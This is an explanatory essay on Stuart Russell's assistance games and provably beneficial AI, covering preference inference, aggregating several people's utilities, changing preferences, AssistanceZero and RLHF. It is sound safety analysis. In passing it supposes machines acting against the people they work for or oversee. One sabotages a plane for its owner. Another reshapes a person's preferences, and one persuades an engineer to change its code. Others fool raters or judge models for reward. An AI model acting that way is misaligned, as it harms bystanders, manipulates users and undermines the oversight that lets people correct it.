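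Four different explanations fit the chess player's moves. Perhaps he wants to win and plays imperfectly, or wants to lose and is just as bad at losing. He may want nothing and simply move that way, or he may have wanted to make exactly the moves he made, in which case he is perfectly rational. Watching more games won't help, because all four explanations predict the same move in every position. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof holds even if the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking him doesn't help either, because his answer is also behavior, and a man who wants to lose and gets everything backwards would also say "I wanted to win."

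When several theories fit the facts equally well, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Flipping the sign of both takes hardly any extra code, so simplicity doesn't distinguish a person who wants something from one who wants the opposite. The theory that a person wanted whatever he did is also very short. A realistic account has to be longer because it must describe people's biases, including how strong they are and for whom. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

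Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the realistic account is always longer than the silly ones. The result about flipped signs doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it's more worrying because a machine that got the sign wrong would work against people in everything it did.

People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and think machines will need some too.

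Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor *resource rationality*, an idea from psychology that many apparent errors come from sensible use of limited time and brainpower. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. A machine that builds in this idea can learn from failed plans, and it gives more weight to choices that people thought about for longer. It can also recognize that a chess player who walks into a checkmate six moves away may have wanted to win but looked only three moves ahead, because a player who wanted to lose would have given away his queen.

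This seems a good reply in practice, but it doesn't refute the theorem. It assumes that people are generally trying to get what they want, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said a machine would need. Few people would dispute that assumption, but the details are more contentious. Suppose a woman who has sworn off cigarettes lights one. She may have given in to a craving, or she may have decided that quitting isn't worth the misery. Both explanations assume she is trying to get what she wants, but they imply opposite answers about whether a machine should buy her another pack. Russell doesn't want designers to put values into machines, but they will have to put in a theory of human error, and in cases like this one that theory determines which wish the machine serves.

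### When there is more than one person

Suppose Robbie has worked out what Harriet wants. Russell considers a machine that is loyal only to her (pp. 215–217). Harriet has forgotten her twentieth anniversary dinner and is due to meet the secretary-general that evening. Robbie could free her evening by causing a computer malfunction on the secretary-general's plane. If Harriet cares about other people, Robbie will know that she would hate this and won't do it. If she doesn't, Robbie has no reason to hold back, and might also spend its spare time stealing from bank accounts for her.

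Making Harriet legally liable for whatever Robbie does gives Robbie a reason to avoid getting caught, rather than a reason to behave well. Under what Russell calls the *loophole principle*, humans generally can't write rules that stop a sufficiently intelligent machine from doing something it has an incentive to do. Much of a loyal machine's bad behavior would also be legal. For example, it would cut in line at the supermarket and walk past a man having a heart attack to keep Harriet's ice cream from melting.

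So the machine has to weigh other people's preferences too. Russell turns to the economist John Harsanyi, who proved a theorem about how to do it. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and the machine's, satisfy the consistency conditions behind expected utility. Suppose also that whenever everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the machine is as well. Then the machine must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities,

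U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because someone with an equal chance of being any of the people affected would choose equal weights.

Harsanyi's conditions are more restrictive than they look. Suppose a coin toss will award either Alice or Bob a prize that is worth 10 to whoever gets it, so each has an expected value of 5. If the alternative gives each of them 5 for certain, and both are indifferent between the two options, the machine must be indifferent too, even though the coin toss always leaves one of them with nothing. Anyone who thinks the machine should prefer the even split has to reject at least one of the conditions.

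A common objection to adding up utilities is that it would justify killing one person for organs that could save five. Russell replies on page 219 that such a policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone, so it would lower total utility. This is a good answer when people know about the policy, but it's weaker against a single killing that nobody ever discovers. That case matters here because Robbie has already shown some ability to act undetectably.

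Choices alone also can't reveal the right scale for a person's utilities. If you multiply all of Alice's utilities by ten, she makes the same choices. This ambiguity is harmless when only one person is involved, and Armstrong and Mindermann set it aside for that reason. But if you add Alice's utilities to Bob's, the multiplication gives hers ten times as much weight. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until somebody decides how to compare one person's utility with another's. Russell lists such comparisons among the unsolved research problems.

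Harsanyi's theorem also implicitly assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about the future. On page 221 of the book, Alice wants to go to the movies and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. Robbie can please both by promising the movies if it rains and the beach if it doesn't, because each expects to get their way. Russell, Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai proved the general result, which Russell gives in his lecture slides *The Future of AI*, that the weights on people's preferences shift towards those whose predictions come true. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice puts the chance of rain at 90 percent and Bob at 20, then rain shifts their weights to a ratio of 0.9 to 0.2, which gives Alice 82 percent of the total weight.

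Everyone accepts this arrangement in advance, since they all think they are right. It's less attractive afterwards, because Bob has lost influence over decisions that have nothing to do with the weather, and badly informed people would keep losing influence.

Some people enjoy the suffering of others. If everyone's gains and losses are simply added up, a thousand spectators who each gain 0.1 from one person's torment outweigh a victim who loses 50. Harsanyi proposed ignoring the preferences of people who actively wish to make others worse off. Most people would probably agree, but the proposal is hard to reconcile with his own principle that only a person's own wants can decide what is good for them, and with Russell's claim that AI researchers should not decide what human preferences should be. Someone would have to define the exclusion and decide whether it covers envy or the wish to see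 a murderer punished.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already add up preferences when they train language models on people's comparisons between answers, and that the result depends on the question they ask. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories, but they might answer differently if asked whether such a model should exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto over such a model.

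### Preferences that change

A person's preferences change over time, and Russell asks in his 2022 essay whether the machine should help the person as they are in 2022, as they will be in 2035, or some average. Newborns have hardly any of the preferences they will have as adults. Russell suspects that they acquire many of them by something like inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), adopting preferences that would explain the behavior of the people around them.

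If people's preferences can change, a machine may satisfy them more easily by changing them. Suppose Harriet wants to climb mountains. A climb is worth 10 to her, but her robot, Robbie, can arrange one only half the time, so the plan is worth 5. If Robbie can gradually turn her into someone who gets 10 from an evening of television, it can deliver that every time. If it scores its plans by the preferences she ends up with, it will choose television. Like click-maximizing feeds, it would be changing the person to suit its objective, though here the objective is her own satisfaction. Robbie would still have this incentive if it were unsure what she currently wants.

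Robbie could instead score everything by Harriet's present preferences, under which an evening of television might be worth 1. That removes Robbie's incentive to follow this plan, but it gives Robbie a reason to stop her from changing at all, since a future Harriet with other tastes would neglect what she cares about now. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest another test: a machine may be manipulating someone if it pushes her into situations where her behavior serves her reward very badly. But the machine can apply this test only if it already knows her reward, and they showed that it can't learn that from behavior alone.

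Some changes in preferences are easy to handle. If Harriet stops wanting a food because she learns that it makes her ill, Robbie can aim for what she would want if she were well informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this approach fails when neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed, as when someone takes up a different way of life. They also worry about people who have adapted to oppression by learning to want very little. A machine that gave such people the little they asked for would be following Russell's first principle.

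Russell's definition of preferences offers a partial answer. Harriet ranks whole lives, including one in which a robot talks her into loving television. If she ranks that life near the bottom, Robbie has a reason not to bring it about. But that is still the present Harriet's ranking, and an infant doesn't have one yet.

### Is there a utility function to find?

All of this assumes that Harriet has a complete ranking, even if it is hard to discover, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt. They give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding $100 to one option would settle the choice, and it plainly might not. A utility function can't represent this,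 because it gives each option a number, so one must come out higher or the two must tie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences have gaps of this kind.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) uses this argument against assistance games. He grants that they handle uncertainty better than other approaches, but they allow for uncertainty only about *which* utility function a person has, not about whether she has one. Robbie rules out that possibility from the start, just as it ruled out a paperclip worth less than 25¢. If she has none, Robbie will treat her hesitation as noise and keep trying to estimate one.

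This objection seems right about the standard form of the game, though how much it matters is less clear. Spizzirri relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Spizzirri treats this view as having shown that the assumption of a utility function is false, which many philosophers would dispute. He also argues that allowing for gaps in people's preferences only postpones the problem, because the machine must eventually act, and asking people about every decision would take too long. But the machine wouldn't have to ask about every decision. Most people can rank two brands of coffee or two routes to the airport, so it could handle choices like those and leave the decision about emigrating to them.

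Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target even where they are complete. People construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or beauty, and a ranking leaves those reasons out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have a general-purpose machine meet the standards of a good assistant, as agreed on by everyone with a stake in it. A good assistant helps the person decide for herself which country is better, without pretending to know the answer. It lets her values develop without steering them, and it may refuse to help her hurt someone. They think much present training already works like this, since the people who rate a model's answers usually judge how helpful or harmless the answers are, rather than saying what they want for themselves.

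Russell can answer some of this. He accepts on pages 217 and 218 that a machine with limited computing power may do better by following moral rules than by calculating every consequence each time, much as a chess program uses a catalog of standard openings. He could adopt most of the good assistant's habits on those grounds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite him as someone who aims machines at people's self-regarding preferences, which is unfair because his book counts concern for others among the things a person can prefer. Their own proposal faces the earlier difficulties too. Somebody still has to use what people say and choose to find out what they think a good assistant would do, and then settle the matter when they disagree.

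Russell also notes in his essay that researchers have extended assistance games to people who don't know their own preferences. That helps with someone who would discover, after a month abroad, that she preferred freedom all along, but not with someone who has no preference to discover. The two cases look much the same from outside, and if a machine keeps pressing for an answer, the second person may make one up to satisfy it. Letting her answer that she can't compare the options, as Benavoli and his coauthors proposed, would be a better start. This means giving up the single utility function, but the machine could still be unsure what she wants and have a reason to ask.

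## What does "provably beneficial" promise, and how much has been proved or built?

Russell calls the phrase "provably beneficial" "an aspiration rather than a promise" (p. 184). He thinks good intentions, industry codes and laws fail too often to rely on when the future of humanity is at stake. He wants a mathematical proof that machines of a particular design will serve people well.

### The theorem Russell hopes for

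Russell sketches such a theorem on page 187. Its assumptions would specify the machine's components, how they connect to each other and to the world, and what its learning algorithms optimize. Its conclusion would be that, with very high probability, the machine does very nearly as well for people as any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could. This would have to hold however smart the components became.

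The comparison is only with machines that have the same resources, because perfection is out of reach. Probably no practical machine can play Go perfectly, and the real world is harder. The conclusion holds only with very high probability, because a machine that learns from experience can be unlucky. If a roulette ball lands on zero forty times in a row, the machine may reasonably decide that the table is rigged, though a fair wheel could produce the same run. The condition about smartness matters most. A machine may be harmless today only because it can't do much, and a proof that relied on this would stop applying after an upgrade.

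### How a sound proof can fail

A proof establishes only what follows from its assumptions, so a theorem about real machines needs assumptions that are true of the real world. Russell compares this with structural engineering, where calculations often assume a perfectly rigid beam. No such beam exists, but the answer is still useful if the forces would barely bend a real one. If large forces press on both ends, however, a slight bend produces sideways forces that bend the beam further, until it fails. In that case, the engineer has to redo the calculation for a flexible beam.

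His other example comes from computer security. Cryptographers can prove that nobody listening on a network can read an encrypted password. An attacker can still recover the password from the sound of the keyboard or the voltage on the power line, known as *side channels*. The proof is valid, but it assumes that everything happens digitally. A proof about AI could fail in the same way if it treated the machine's program as sealed off from the world, because a machine that can't rewrite its own code might persuade an engineer to do it.

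Russell says that assuming a rational human is like assuming a rigid beam, and probably much worse. The hotel example supports him, because even rare mistakes by Harriet were enough to make a confident Robbie book without asking. He also warns against fixing a failed proof by adding assumptions. If a proof works only when the machine's code never changes, researchers should design a machine that has no incentive to change the critical parts.

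Some assumptions are unavoidable, and Russell labels these "otherwise we might as well go home." One is that the universe follows fairly constant laws that a machine can discover, without which learning would be useless. This is hard to dispute. Another is that people have roughly coherent and more or less stable preferences about what happens, which is less secure because preferences change and some options are hard to rank.

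There is a gap on the machine's side too. On pages 209 and 210, Russell asks what it means to say that a machine has a particular purpose. AlphaGo, the Go program, seems to have the purpose of winning. But when it calculates that its opponent has a winning strategy, it plays more or less at random and doesn't set traps. In other positions, its mistakes might look just like those of a machine whose purpose was to give its opponent an exciting game. Russell concludes that talk of a robot with "purpose P" helps intuition but can't lead to theorems about real machines. This is awkward for his first principle, which gives the machine a single purpose.

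### What researchers have proved

Among the main results for assistance games, Russell's 2022 essay lists the off-switch theorem and a result that a machine solving such a game has non-negative value to the human, under certain assumptions about the machine's prior. For example, if doing nothing is an option, a machine that correctly works out which option is best on average won't choose one that is worse on average than doing nothing.

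The prior matters because the machine uses it to calculate the average. Suppose Robbie can't reach Harriet and must decide alone whether to book the hotel. With its original prior of −40 to +60, it books. If the true range is −60 to +40, such bookings lose 10 on average. Even with the right prior, Harriet can lose on any particular booking. The standard is also low, since a robot that never leaves its box has non-negative value. Slides by Russell (2017) had included a stronger "desired theorem", that the human is provably better off with the robot.

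The essay also says that a machine will generally avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know, which Russell calls "minimally invasive" behavior. Suppose Harriet's vase could stand in any of ten places. If Robbie knows nothing about vases but assumes that Harriet chose the present place, it can infer that the other nine are probably worse, so it leaves the vase alone. This reasoning is weaker where nobody chose the present arrangement, as in the deep ocean, or where Harriet has been too busy to move the vase.

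According to Russell, even a machine that knows nothing about human preferences will take actions that give people more options. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a similar idea to programming. Its assistant writes only the code that a language model can easily predict, and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer. It doesn't try to infer the programmer's goal, so it avoids the difficulties of reading preferences from behavior, but it also can't help with anything unusual.

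The guarantees for assistance games apply to a machine that has found the best strategy, which is usually too hard to compute. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows how a simpler machine can fail, using a block-building example in which a person wants one of two shapes. The simpler machine assumes she is building as if she were alone. If it starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it will build that shape whatever she does.

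*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell coauthored, proves the first guarantees for efficient algorithms that learn to play repeated assistance games. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, and the machine sees only her action and responds. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of strategies. The algorithms avoid searching them all by exploiting diminishing returns, meaning that one more useful signal for the human to send adds less value when she already has several.

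Over many rounds, the pair's average reward is guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. Learning may be slow, since halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about sixteen times as many rounds, or four times as many if the human and the machine agree on a code beforehand.

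This is real progress on the mathematics, but the conditions are demanding. The human must also follow a prescribed algorithm, and the machine sees the true reward after every round. Her preferences can change, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the possibility of the machine manipulating them is excluded by assumption. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so if the best strategies always earned 1, a machine could meet the 63 percent standard while giving her the worst possible result in more than a third of rounds. The existing theorems cover abstract games in which researchers have specified everything that can happen, whereas the theorem Russell hopes for would cover a physical machine of any intelligence among real people.

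### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells with ten possible block types (counting air). Only the person can see the blueprint. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each incorrect change.

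A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. An assistant that doesn't know the goal places many wrong blocks at first, so the assistant trained with PPO learned to build almost nothing. One attempted fix rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues note that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

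AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and the scoring, but an assistant isn't told what the human will do next or which blocks she wants. A neural network therefore predicts both, and the search uses those predictions to choose the assistant's next move.

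The assistant needs a simulated human to practice with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight models of human behavior. Models trained only to maximize reward built much faster than real people, finishing 99 or 100 percent of a house in ten minutes compared with 80 percent. The best model that only imitated people finished 41 percent, because its small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which finished 75 percent.

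They compared the resulting assistant, AssistanceZero, with two that they trained more like today's language models. One learned to predict what a human builder would do, and the other also learned to imitate an expert assistant. The simulated human needed 245 actions per house when working alone, 240 with the predictor, 241 with the imitator, and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about 26 percent of the house itself.

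Real people then built the same house alone and with different assistants, in random order after a practice round. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one extra block, it removed the other extra blocks.

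These results are good evidence that assistance games can work at a much larger scale than before. They are weaker evidence about safety. The assistant trained on houses from the same collection as the test houses, so its prior was roughly right, and people had a blueprint of exactly what they wanted. The assistant could wait, move, and place or break blocks, but the game had no off switch.

### Human feedback and language models

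Laidlaw and colleagues hope that assistance games will replace *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, developers fit a *reward model* that predicts which answers people will prefer, and the chatbot is then trained further to give answers that score highly. The researchers didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, because people would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left.

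Suppose a chatbot writes a program with a bug that the user won't notice. A rater who misses the bug approves the program, so RLHF rewards it. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on whether the program does what the user wanted, so the chatbot has an incentive to look for the bug. It also has an incentive to ask what the user meant, because the payoff covers the whole conversation. RLHF typically scores one answer at a time, which discourages questions.

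Russell goes further on pages 207 and 208, arguing that if human feedback defines what a machine is trying to maximize, the machine will inevitably learn to control people and force them to give it the highest reward. In an assistance game, feedback is only evidence about the reward, so a machine that faked it would destroy information it needs. "Inevitably" seems too strong for a chatbot whose training has ended, since it has no more reward to collect. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that training on feedback can encourage answers that fool people.

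But something still has to supply the true payoff during training. In Minecraft, a computer can count the correct blocks. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a second language model could read the task description and judge whether the chatbot completed the task. This would remove the incentive to fool the simulated user, but the chatbot could still gain by fooling the judge.

It is also unclear whether language models fit the standard model. RLHF comes fairly close, because it optimizes the chatbot against a reward model that people built beforehand. Before that stage, a language model learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote. Designers choose that training objective, but it doesn't specify anything for the model to achieve in the world. Since 2023, Russell has argued that a system trained to imitate human writing may absorb the goals of the people who wrote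 it.

In an assistance game, by contrast, the machine predicts people's goals without adopting them, as with the official who takes bribes. A machine that absorbs people's goals poses a different danger from the King Midas problem, because nobody stated the objective it ends up with. It is also harder to prove anything about such a machine, since it has no explicit objective or prior to reason about.

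Developers can still build an assistance game around a language model. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called REVOIR, which decides whether to act on an ambiguous request or ask about it first. A language model lists things the user might mean and gives each a weight. REVOIR then simulates the user's possible answers to a question, estimates how much they would improve the result, and subtracts a penalty for bothering the user. It asks only if asking still scores higher than acting immediately.

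On a set of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often calculated that asking for clarification first had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

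REVOIR also offers a practical way to get a broad prior, since a language model can suggest wishes that no programmer thought to list. But a language model also predicts the user's answers and scores the results, so all three steps can miss the same wish. The tests also used language models in place of human users.

That matters because a simulated user can be a poor guide to real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that using a larger language model to play the user didn't produce better assistants. Larger models did help when researchers first trained them on what real users had written.

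### Evidence instead of proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell wrote with David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a more modular route to guarantees. It calls for a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification within that model. For an insulin pump, the model would describe how doses change blood sugar, and the specification might limit the chance of blood sugar falling dangerously low. Specifying that limit is easier than specifying everything a patient cares about.

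The weak point is the model of the world. Doctors can test a model of blood sugar, but a system that talks to millions of people would need a model of what they might do afterwards. The proof would also not cover effects that the model omitted, which is the side-channel problem.

For now, developers offer evidence rather than proof. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's use of *safety cases*, which are arguments from evidence that a system is safe. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Russell wants a guarantee that holds however smart the machine becomes, but a conclusion that rests on limited capabilities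 gets weaker as models become more capable.

On page 183 of the book, Russell wrote that general regulation of AI would make sense only once researchers could design systems that were, as far as possible, provably safe and beneficial. His call for compulsory certification, which InternetUA reported in October 2026, doesn't require such designs to exist first. The change seems sensible, since regulators can demand tests and engineering analysis without a proof that covers everything that might go wrong.

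OpenAI also supports mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do, along with California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Certification would still have to cover people who don't want to comply. Russell was pessimistic about this in his 2022 essay. He compared the problem to malware and warned that someone who wanted to take over the world could remove the safeguards.
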